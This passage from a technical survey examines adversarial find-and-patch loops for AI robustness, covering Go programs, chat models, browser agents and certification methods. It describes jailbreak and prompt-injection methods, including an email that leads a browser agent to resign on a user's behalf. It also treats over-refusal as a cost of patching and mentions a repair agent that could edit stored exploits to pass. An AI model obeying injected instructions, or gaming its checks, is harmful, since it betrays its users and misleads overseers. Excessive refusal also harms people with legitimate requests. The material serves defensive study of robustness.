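Storing attacks takes little memory, but re-solving or retraining with all of them may take a lot of compute. Mutapcic and Boyd suggest keeping only the most violated constraints, typically three to five for each variable. They tested this on their problem with 50 variables, keeping at most 250 constraints. The loop converged more slowly and erratically than when it kept every constraint, but it still reached the optimal value.

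Dropping constraints can be safe when the problem is convex. If the best candidate satisfies a constraint with room to spare, removing that constraint does not change which candidate is best. Adding a new attack as a constraint and re-solving then can't improve the objective, so the loop can't return to an earlier candidate that scored better, even though the developer has dropped some of the attacks that ruled it out.

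Without convexity, the same rule can cause a cycle. Suppose the developer wants the smallest possible setting θ between 0 and 10. Attack X succeeds against every setting below 3, and attack Y succeeds against every setting from 3 up to but not including 5. The best setting that resists both is 5. This is well above the settings where X succeeds, so the developer drops X. With only Y left to resist, the best setting is 0, but X succeeds there. She adds X back, returns to 5 and drops X again.

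Neural networks are not convex, so a developer can't assume an old attack is no longer needed in training just because the current model resists it easily. The recommended three constraints per parameter doesn't help either, since that would mean billions of attacks. A sensible compromise is to drop old attacks from training but keep them all in the test set, and return any that succeed again to training. The model can still forget earlier fixes, but the developer finds out before release.

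### Patches that fix one attack and miss its variants

A patch can preserve every earlier fix and still be too narrow. Software security has a longer record of this than AI does. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a library used in building Java programs, fixed a flaw that let an archive write files outside the chosen folder. The new check tested whether each file's destination began with the folder's name. This stopped the reported attack but still allowed files to be written to a neighbouring folder whose name began with the chosen folder's full name. The maintainers fixed this more than nine years later.

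*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automated repairs have such gaps, using a find-and-patch loop on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. One AI agent writes an exploit that demonstrates the flaw, and another repairs the program. The first agent then attacks the repaired program, for up to four rounds. Each exploit that works is kept as a requirement, so the final repair must block all of them.

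In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a repair that had already blocked the original exploit. This may overstate the number of distinct attacks, because the system did not check whether a new exploit merely reworded an old one. Success did not become rarer in later rounds. The attacker found a new exploit in 41% of the runs that reached the first round of attacks on a repair, and in 37%, 53% and 50% of those that reached the second, third and fourth. Only eight runs reached the fourth round, so the later figures are rough. Four of those eight were still producing new exploits when the loop ended.

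To test the final repairs, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote separate exploits by hand and withheld them from both agents. The official fix stops some of these exploits but not others. The table shows the average share that each method's repairs blocked, counting any vulnerability the method failed to repair as zero.

| Repair method | Exploits the official fix stops | Exploits it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
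| One repair from a written description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Repair must also block one working exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full loop of attacks and repairs | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain came from attacking the repaired program. Giving the agent one working exploit made a difference small enough to be due to chance, and in one case it made the repair worse. In that case, the agent that saw the exploit fixed only the route the exploit used, while the agent that had only the description fixed more routes. The attacker found no way past the narrower repair, so the loop never widened it.

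Even the full loop's repairs blocked every withheld exploit of the first type for only 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for a single repair. Testing a repair only on the original attack can greatly overstate its success. LoopRepair, an earlier repair system, repaired 30 of 40 vulnerabilities by its own check, which reruns one crashing input. The researchers could score 39 of those 40, and LoopRepair's repairs blocked every withheld exploit of the first type for only 10 of them.

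These percentages do not carry over to language models, where attacks succeed only some of the time and no official fix shows how broad a patch should be. But the reason for withholding exploits applies to any find-and-patch loop. If the same attack is used both to write a patch and to test it, a patch that blocks only that attack gets a perfect score.

### Patches that block legitimate requests

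A developer can patch all the variants of an attack by blocking everything that resembles it, but the model may then refuse harmless requests too, which researchers call over-refusal. The constraints from attacks don't prevent this, because a model that refuses everything satisfies them all.

In Rhodes's experiment from the previous section, the revised checklists caught slightly more violations but raised many more false alarms. If 100 of every 1,000 responses are violations, they catch about three more of them and wrongly flag about 140 more acceptable responses. This result is a warning about such loops, but it doesn't measure a chat model's refusal rate, because the checklists judged responses rather than deciding what a model would answer. In the MLCommons results mentioned earlier, three systems gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests, which hints at over-refusal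 in chat models themselves.

False alarms also add up as a developer adds filters. If 20 filters each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, none would look bad when tested alone, but together they block about 18% if their errors are independent.

Even a low false-alarm rate can mean many wrong refusals, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose a model receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and currently complies with 100 of the harmful ones. A patch prevents 50 of those harmful responses but makes the model refuse another 0.5% of legitimate requests, or about 5,000. That is 100 wrong refusals for each harmful response prevented, which may be worthwhile if the harm is severe, but not if it is minor.

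The average also doesn't show which requests the model refuses. If all the extra refusals come from the 1% of traffic closest to the blocked topic, the model now refuses about half of those requests. A patch against questions about poisoning might hardly change the overall rate while making the model useless to nurses who ask about overdoses. A random sample of requests would contain few of these cases, so the developer needs to write harmless test requests that resemble the attacks.

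Automated tests of normal use can miss such damage. Iranmanesh and colleagues required every repair to pass regression tests, which check that a program still does what it did before, and then had two people review it. When GPT-5.6-luna was the agent, the reviewers rejected 26 repairs that had passed the automated checks. Their criteria included unintended changes to the program's behavior, weakened security, and interference with tests.

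### Testing a patch before accepting it

Before accepting a patch, the developer should replay all the old attacks, not only the latest one. For a chat model, one replay of each is not enough, since an attack that succeeds in 10% of attempts takes about 30 runs to catch reliably. Iranmanesh and colleagues distinguish attacks that the program blocked from attacks that did not run properly, for instance because of a timeout or a broken test, and give a repair no credit for the latter. Their system also stops the repairing agent from editing or deleting the stored exploits, which would be an easier way to pass than fixing the program.

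To find patches that are too narrow, the developer can write several variants of each new attack and train on only some of them. If she writes ten, trains on five, and the patched model resists all five of those but only one of the withheld five, it has learned the examples rather than a general fix. The withheld variants should differ in more than wording, for example by using another language or spreading the request over several messages. Once she has patched against the withheld variants, she needs new ones, just as she would with a held-out attacker.

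Harmless requests need the same before-and-after comparison. For each attack, the developer can write a request that is as similar as possible but clearly acceptable, then run all of these requests on the old and patched models. If the patched model refuses none of 300, the true refusal rate on such requests could still be about 1%.

No test set covers everything that a patch might change, so it also helps to limit how far the model moves. One way is the penalty mentioned earlier, which Mutapcic and Boyd add to the objective:

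$$\text{objective}(\theta)+\gamma\,\lVert\theta-\theta_k\rVert^2 .$$

Here θₖ is the previous candidate and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The new candidate must still satisfy all the stored constraints. In their experiment with 50 variables, the loop converged very rapidly with γ = 0.1 and the exact attacker, and the collection did not grow much beyond 250 constraints even though the loop dropped none. In a neural network, a small change in the weights can still change behaviour a lot, so the developer should also compare the two models' responses on ordinary prompts. She should sometimes compare the new candidate with the original model instead of the previous candidate, because 20 small changes in the same direction add up to a large one.

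Limiting drift too strictly makes patches narrow, as in the earlier example of a filter whose threshold moved only one step at a time. Closeness to the previous model is therefore a good way to choose between patches that have passed the tests on withheld variants, but a poor goal when designing a patch from only one attack.

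## What happened when the loop was run for several rounds

A loop's records show only how well the model resists the loop's own attacker. Testing the model further requires training a new attacker against the final version after the rounds are finished. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports this test on programs that play Go. The rules of Go determine who won, so there is no risk of misjudging whether an attack succeeded. The attack set is also narrow because an attacker can only make legal moves, and the defending programs already play far better than people.

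### Patching a Go program by hand

The main defender was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. It picks moves using a search guided by a neural network, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The attacker was a smaller network that trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but couldn't read its weights.

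Earlier researchers had used this method to find the cyclic attack, in which the attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the ring. Their attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 KataGo network, although it otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer patched the program by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Researchers then trained new attackers against the patched networks. The table gives each new attacker's win rate when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and the compute used to train it, in days on one V100 chip, not counting the training of the older attacker it started from.

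| KataGo network | New cyclic attacker's win rate | Extra training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 |

After the first patch, new attackers won more often and took less compute to train. Three patched networks are too few to establish a trend, especially since Tseng and colleagues think a slow training schedule made the December 2023 attacker use an unusually large amount of compute. But these figures give no sign that attacks were running out.

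The December 2023 network also lost to a different kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues started another attacker from an early version of the original one, saved before it had discovered rings, so that it would explore more widely. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo played as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating a board position prevented this. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

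In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attackers that had beaten the December network. By May the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. But the next cyclic attacker still won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits, and 56% even when KataGo used 65,536.

### Nine automated rounds

Tseng and colleagues then automated the loop and ran it for nine rounds, starting from the unpatched 2022 network. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Once the defender's win rate levelled off, the attacker trained against it until the attacker either won most games at a chosen number of visits or reached its training limit.

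The defender's training data included games from all earlier rounds, although Tseng and colleagues had not planned this. With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on and kept beating earlier attackers. Later rounds therefore didn't undo earlier fixes, which could have made the loop cycle.

The ninth attacker, which no defender trained against, beat the final defender in most games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers that had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. Dashes mark combinations with no reported win rate.

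| Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker from the loop | – | 59% | 42% |
| New attacker, started from an early version of the original | 81% | 4% | – |
| New attacker, started from the finished original | 91% | 5% | – |

The loop made the program harder to beat when it searches more. The original attacker had moved quickly from beating the unpatched network at low visits to beating it at high visits, but both new attackers stalled. Tseng and colleagues warn that such training can stall for a long time and then improve suddenly, so the low win rates at 4,096 visits don't prove the defender is safe there. The ninth attacker shows that successful attacks exist even at 65,536 visits.

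Weak attacks can lead a developer to stop the loop too early. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attackers did poorly against defenders that used 16 visits or more. From these results alone, a developer could have concluded after round 8 that the program was nearly secure. But the ninth attacker, which trained for 1,005 GPU-days compared with 308 for the eighth, beat every defender in the series, including those that had resisted their own attackers. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck.

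Finding attacks also took much more compute than fixing them. The nine patches took 282 GPU-days and the nine attackers 5,114, about 18 times as much. The new attacker that won 81% of games took 1,401 GPU-days. That is about a third of the roughly 4,400 GPU-days used for the nine patches and the eight attackers trained between them. It is only 5% of all the compute behind the final defender, but most of that compute went into learning ordinary Go. The loop also weakened the program's ordinary play, since the unpatched network beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

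All the attackers in this loop used rings that differed mainly in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. A person who can beat one of these attackers can almost certainly beat them all, but the defender had to learn each variant separately. This looks more like the slow case of the spacing argument, in which each attack rules out only very similar models, than a cut through the middle of the search space.

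Their third defence changed the program's design instead of its training data. Some people suspected that convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches, could not judge large rings properly. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a transformer, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They also mention a hybrid of the two designs that another group published in 2024. It resisted known ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

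### Three rounds on a language model

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024. The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, without any examples of jailbreaks. Its reward multiplies a score for how convincing and specific the answer is by a score for how well the answer serves the original request, so the attacker gets almost no reward if it obtains an answer by making the request harmless.

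The patch has two stages. After the first, reinforcement learning on the successful rewrites, the model refused 48% of them. For the second, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many responses from this model, picked the best refusals, and trained the model on them along with helpful answers to harmless requests.

They tested each version of the model with five attack methods that were not used in its training. The harm score in the table is 0 for a refusal and otherwise depends on how convincing and specific the answer is, with a maximum of 1. The scores for CHASE's own attacker are averages over two sets of requests.

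| | Before patching | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm score, five held-out attacks | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Own attacker: share of attempts answered | – | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Own attacker: mean harm score | – | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Markasserithodi and colleagues call the shrinking improvements "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". The held-out score fell by 0.207 in the first round, 0.110 in the second and 0.047 in the third. If each further improvement were half the previous one, the score would level off at about 0.07. If each further round instead cut the score by 30%, as the third did, it would approach zero. Three rounds are too few to show which is more likely. Even if the score has nearly stopped changing, the model may still be vulnerable.

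The results with CHASE's own attacker are less encouraging. It got answers more often in each round, but the answers became vaguer and less convincing. Markasserithodi and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker can no longer get past the defences while keeping the original intent. However, its harm score hardly fell between the second and third rounds, going from 0.311 to 0.306 on one of the two sets of requests. On that set the model answered 70% of the attempts, and the answers had a mean score of 0.44. That average could mean that every answer was mediocre, or that 44% were fully harmful and the rest worthless. Only the first case would support the claim that the attacks had lost their quality.

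The third attacker also trained against the second-round model. Markasserithodi and colleagues do not report training an attacker against the third-round model. In Go, the ninth attacker provided that kind of test.

The results on held-out attacks are stronger evidence, because they show that the patches also work against attacks that weren't used to make them. In a control experiment, Markasserithodi and colleagues ran the same patching procedure on attacks from PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to refusals. On one set of requests, PAIR's harm score fell from 0.629 to 0.080, but the mean over all five attack methods fell by only 29%, compared with 43% after one round of CHASE. Testing only with PAIR would therefore have led to choosing the patch that did worse on average.

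One held-out attack, translating requests into less common languages, became more effective. On one set of requests, its harm score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 in the first round and was still 0.104 after the third. These scores are low, but the change resembles the earlier example of a filter that improved in English and got worse in other languages.

Markasserithodi and colleagues measured the side effects of patching only for round 1. The patched model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports 84% for the unpatched model on the same test. The patched model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Without these figures for rounds 2 and 3, it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the model refusing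 more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

### Training the attacker and defender together

When the rounds are separate, the attacker can specialize in attacking a model that is about to change. To avoid this, three other methods train attacker and defender within a single run. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles and neither role sees the other's reasoning. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents AdvGame, which uses two separate models. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses two models but freezes each while the other trains. Its attacker is first taught 20 ways of rewriting a request, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks.

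Self-RedTeam and MAGIC come with theorems about a defender at equilibrium, the state in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Liu and colleagues assume that a judge gives unsafe responses a negative reward and refusals a reward of zero, and that the attacker tries to make the defender's reward as low as possible. The theorem then has a short proof:

1. The defender could refuse everything and get zero, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero.
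2. If some prompt gave the defender a negative average reward, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt.
3. At equilibrium the attacker has no such improvement left, so no prompt gives a negative average reward.

This is an average over the defender's random responses, so it still allows an occasional unsafe response to a prompt. Wen and colleagues rule that out with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing earns at least zero, so every response the defender might give must also earn at least zero. But this definition already assumes most of what a developer wants from training. The proof does not use the attacker, and the theorem gives no method for finding such a defender.

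*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* proves no theorem of this kind. It argues that a unique equilibrium exists if the defender can choose its response to each prompt independently. A neural network can't do this, because changing its weights to fix one response also changes others.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues concede that reaching one exactly is hard in practice, and Wen and colleagues call computing their equilibrium "generally intractable" for large models. They train by alternating updates, which can cycle, as the last section explained. In both theorems, "safe" means only safe according to the judge.

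The two theorems also leave out the penalty that all three methods impose on the defender for moving too far from the original model. Under such a penalty, the ideal defender multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to one, so no response that the original model could give reaches zero probability. With β = 0.1, the value AdvGame uses, a reward difference of 1 between a safe and an unsafe response divides the odds of the unsafe one by about 22,000, but a difference of 0.3 divides them by only 20. Even a perfectly trained defender could therefore fail against an attacker who makes enough attempts.

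In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all three methods made the model more resistant to attacks that adapt to its responses. The rates below are the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded.

| Method | PAIR, before and after training | Most successful adaptive attack after training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 30.5% → 18.5% | 80%, multi-turn conversation |
| AdvGame | 45.0% → 7.2% | 25.3%, optimized character strings |
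| MAGIC | 44.4% → 25.3% | 85.4%, multi-turn conversation |

The rows aren't a fair ranking, because each team used its own judge and settings, and AdvGame's evaluation included no multi-turn attack. MAGIC's 85.4% also counts a request as broken if any of ten strategies works. Of the individual attack prompts, 43.0% succeeded, down from 50.7%. Still, most of the gains came on attacks similar to those in training. In the AdvGame evaluation, AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR, but slightly worse (25.3% versus 23.4%) against the optimized strings, which are meaningless to a human reader. AdvGame's attacker writes only readable text, and the paper excludes unreadable attacks from its aims.

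It is also unclear how much the defender gains from an attacker that keeps learning. When AdvGame's attacker didn't learn to attack better, ready-made jailbreaks from HarmBench succeeded 5.1% of the time instead of 4.7%, but those from WildJailbreak succeeded 16.6% of the time instead of 8.5%. Two other design changes raised the HarmBench rate more. It rose to 14.1% when the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, and to 19.9% when the latest models generated the training examples instead of a moving average of recent models.

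For MAGIC, freezing the attacker lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 12.7%. But the defender answered only 81% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 94.5% for the full method. In this experiment, training the attacker seems to have helped mainly by reducing over-refusal.

Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit to the variety of attacks when the defender learned too. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, but when both sides learned, no tactic made up more than 30%. This fits Tava's finding that updating the defender delays, but doesn't prevent, the attacker's narrowing to fewer tactics.

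Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved at first, but further progress became harder as the defender adapted. They describe the game as settling into an equilibrium, but a stuck attacker would produce the same pattern, as it did in rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the Go experiment. The 85.4% success rate of multi-turn attacks also shows that training didn't reach the equilibrium in the theorem, at least if the judge recognizes those responses as unsafe.

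### A deployed loop without published success rates

OpenAI ran its loop on the Atlas browser agent while the product was in use. Its attacker could test a draft attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returned the agent's actions and private reasoning, which the attacker used to revise the draft and try again, sometimes several times. Outside attackers don't see this reasoning, so OpenAI expected its attacker to have an advantage over them.

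In one attack the attacker found, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that some of its strategies had not appeared in human red teaming or in outside reports.

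OpenAI responded by training the agent on the new attacks and changing the monitoring, the instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. By December 2025 it had released a newly trained version to all Atlas users. It also planned to add real-world attacks to the loop, which helps with blind spots because those attacks come from people outside the company.

The company did not expect the loop to end. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Its stated goal was to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, but it published neither success rates nor the number of rounds, so outsiders can't tell how much each round achieved. The search found new attack strategies, but that doesn't show how many remained.

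### The cost of attack and defence

If a loop is not going to end, a developer can still measure whether each round increases the computation an attack needs, and by how much. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using classifiers such as spam filters built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Their main attacker used gradients to search for a short string that, when added to the end of a text, makes the classifier give the wrong answer. In each round, the researchers added 200 new attacks to a pool, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

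On several tasks, the attack success rate (here the share of previously correct answers that became wrong) fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The classifiers also resisted a stronger version of the same attack and a weaker attack of another type. But when Howe and colleagues moved the attack string from the end of the text to the beginning, the classifiers did not resist reliably at any size. The search method was the same, but the attacks used in training had never put the string at the beginning.

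They then compared how much compute each side needs to hold the success rate at 2%. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. If each doubling by the defender forced the attacker to use 40% more, for example, then after ten doublings the defender would use 1,024 times as much compute and the attacker only about 29 times as much. The compute an attacker needs still grows without limit, but each increase takes more and more compute from the defender.

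Model size could change this balance. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to train to a given level of robustness, and they also took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it, though they are extrapolating from small classifiers and one kind of defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that larger chat models take more compute to attack, but it did not find that their resistance to jailbreaks improves to the same degree. Much of the increase may come from the extra compute needed to run each query on a larger model.

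The results also depend on measuring attack compute one input at a time. Howe and colleagues optimized a separate string for each text. An attacker who finds one jailbreak that works on many requests needs less compute per request, and can share the jailbreak with other people for free. The defender's training compute is also spread over many attacks, so which side has the advantage in practice depends on how widely each can reuse its work.

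### Termination, diminishing returns or cycling

None of these runs shows the termination that the theorems describe, in which a perfect attacker finds no violation above the tolerance. Old attacks often had low success rates, but these rates were usually measured with attackers that no longer adapted to the latest model.

Diminishing returns are clearest in the work of Howe and colleagues, where steadily raising the effort an attack takes requires ever larger increases in training. CHASE seems to show the same pattern on held-out attacks, although it ran only three rounds and its own attacker's score had almost stopped falling. The Go loop made the defender harder to beat at high levels of search, but progress was too irregular to predict the effect of a tenth round. The published results for Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC compare finished models with the originals, so they don't show whether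 new attackers trained from scratch at successive stages would have had less and less success.

Whether the Go programs cycled depends on what counts as the same attack. Individual attackers that lost to one defender kept losing to later ones, so earlier patches still held. But the general cyclic attack came back in every round of the automated loop, each time with a slightly different ring. A developer who logged each ring as a separate bug would have recorded nine successful fixes, even though each new defender could still be beaten by capturing a ring.

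## Deciding when to stop and what can then be claimed

None of those loops ended with a perfect attacker finding nothing, so their developers had to decide when to stop. A developer can base that decision on a proof, random trials, the attacks found so far or the resources needed to find more. In roughly that order, these support weaker and weaker claims, and each claim depends on assumptions that are easy to forget when the result is reported as a single number.

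### Proving that no allowed attack works

A verifier that finishes its search is a perfect attacker, because it either finds a violation or proves that none exists. Many verifiers compute bounds on what each layer of a network can output. Suppose the input x can be anything from −1 to 1, and a small network computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and adds them. The output must never exceed 1.5. Each of the two units outputs at most 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the requirement. The verifier then splits the range at 0. When x is negative the first unit outputs 0, and when x is positive the second one does, so in both halves the sum is at most 1. These two calculations prove the requirement for every input in the range. But a large network may need too many splits for the verifier to finish.

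α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, combines such limits with splitting, and also uses cutting planes to tighten the limits. The report by Kaulen and colleagues shows how little one proof covers. A typical task is one network, one image, one limit on the changes to that image, and a time limit. A hundred such images at 3.6 minutes each would use up the six hours allowed for a benchmark. Verifiers can also have bugs. The rules deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, and since the organizers generally didn't know the true answer, they settled disagreements by checking whether the tool that reported a violation could produce it. A false proof would therefore go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

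Randomized smoothing works on larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If p is above one half, then, as *RRISE* (2026) explains, no change to the image smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Since p has to be estimated, the method uses a lower confidence limit for it, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The original experiments used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, which comes to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes each.

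The guaranteed region is small. A CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255, the limit used in earlier sections, gives a change of overall size 1.74, three times the radius in the example. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, R would be only about 0.95 at this noise level. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also has a guarantee that limits the overall size of a change but attacks that limit the change to each coordinate, so it presents the comparison as a consistency check, not a proof.

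Fewer images have a guarantee at larger radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for several earlier methods on CIFAR10, where the radius limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values. The best of them classified 69.8% of images correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5, but only 29.2% with a radius of 3. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a sum of about 96.

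A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input, so it is certified everywhere but useless. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong answer stays the same. This is easy to notice on a test set with known labels, but in deployment nobody has the labels.

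A chat model has no formal requirement to verify, so its developer could at most prove something about a small component, such as a classifier with a fixed list of numerical inputs.

### Clean random trials

Without a proof, the developer can test the model on N inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. If the model fails on a share p of such inputs, the chance that all N trials are clean is (1 − p)ᴺ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. So after N clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

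After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. To limit the expected number of failures to one, she would need 30 million clean trials. If the judge misses 24% of failures, as in the FAR.AI check described earlier, the bound after 1,000 trials rises to about 0.39%, or 39,000 failures.

The trials have to be independent, come from the kind of use the claim describes, and not be used in developing the patches. Under the survival rule, a developer who patches after each failure and stops at the first model with a clean run needs a longer run.

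Like the earlier guarantees for randomly drawn examples, the rule of three does not hold against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Suppose the model fails on one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random prompts then has a 90% chance of finding no failures. But an attacker who knows one of the bad prompts can send it every time and get a failure rate of 100%.

Red teamers can measure rare failures with fewer trials if the judge gives a graded score. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with a random batch of prompts and keep the ones with the worst responses. They generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as bad, keep the worst of these, and repeat until some cross the failure threshold. The estimated probability of a failure is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the last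 batch that crosses the threshold. For example, if three stages each keep the worst tenth and 40 of the last 200 prompts cross the threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. At that rate, 200 random prompts would have a 96% chance of producing no failures.

Eshra and colleagues used this to study responses that are far too long or repetitive, which a program can score by degree. A judge that returns only 0 or 1 could not pick out the worst tenth of a batch of acceptable responses. Their prompts were random strings of tokens built from another model's vocabulary, and the probabilities changed with the choice of that model. They therefore recommend using the results to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict how often users will see a failure.

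### Random constraints for convex problems

Random sampling can also choose a model's settings, with no attacker and no rounds. Calafiore and Campi introduced this method, the scenario approach, in 2005. The developer draws N constraints at random and finds the best setting that satisfies all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state the main theorem. If the problem is convex with d variables and

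$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\Big),$$

then with probability at least 1 − β, the chosen setting violates at most a share ε of all constraints, weighted by how likely each one is to be drawn.

For d = 10, ε = 1% and β = one in a million, the formula gives 4,763.1, so 4,764 random constraints are enough, however many there are in total. Raising the confidence by lowering β to one in ten billion requires only about 1,840 more, whereas halving ε doubles the number required.

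Campi and colleagues also give the exact condition behind the formula, which reduces the number of constraints needed in the example to about 3,300. For a single variable, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the same calculation as in the rule of three. This applies to the threshold filter, whose only variable is the threshold. If the developer sets the threshold just below the lowest score among 300 random harmful messages, she can be 95% confident that the filter lets through at most 1% of such messages.

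The theorem needs convexity because it relies on only a few constraints determining the solution. In two dimensions, for example, the best point of a polygon is usually a corner where two sides meet, and removing any other side does not move it. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d constraints matter, in the sense that removing one of them changes the solution. Without convexity, more than d can matter. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) gives a two-variable problem in which removing any one of the six constraints changes the solution. For a neural network, nobody knows in advance how many of the sampled constraints will matter. Even if the convex formula applied, a billion parameters and ε = 1% would require 200 billion constraints.

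Campi, Garatti and Ramponi offer a replacement that gives a guarantee after the problem is solved. The developer solves the problem with N constraints, then looks for a smaller group of k constraints that produces the same solution on its own. A smaller group gives a stronger guarantee. With N = 1,000 and β = one in a million, the solution violates at most 5.4% of constraints if k = 6, and at most 7.7% if k = 11. If half of the constraints are needed, the bound is 76%, which is useless.

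Applying this to a network could take up to 1,000 training runs, because the basic way to find the smaller group is to leave out each constraint in turn and retrain. Training would also have to satisfy every sampled constraint and produce the same model each time it ran on the same data. Like the rule of three, the guarantee would limit only the share of randomly drawn constraints that the model violates, not the success of someone who searches for violations.

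### Estimating what the attacker has not yet found

If the attacker still succeeds sometimes, the developer can use those successes to estimate what the attacker has missed. For example, if she sorts 200 successes into kinds and 12 kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. The estimate comes from setting aside each success in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. The kind is missing in exactly 12 cases.

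In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He ran a fuzzer on an image library, found no crashes, and counted the different paths the inputs took through the code.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
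| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |

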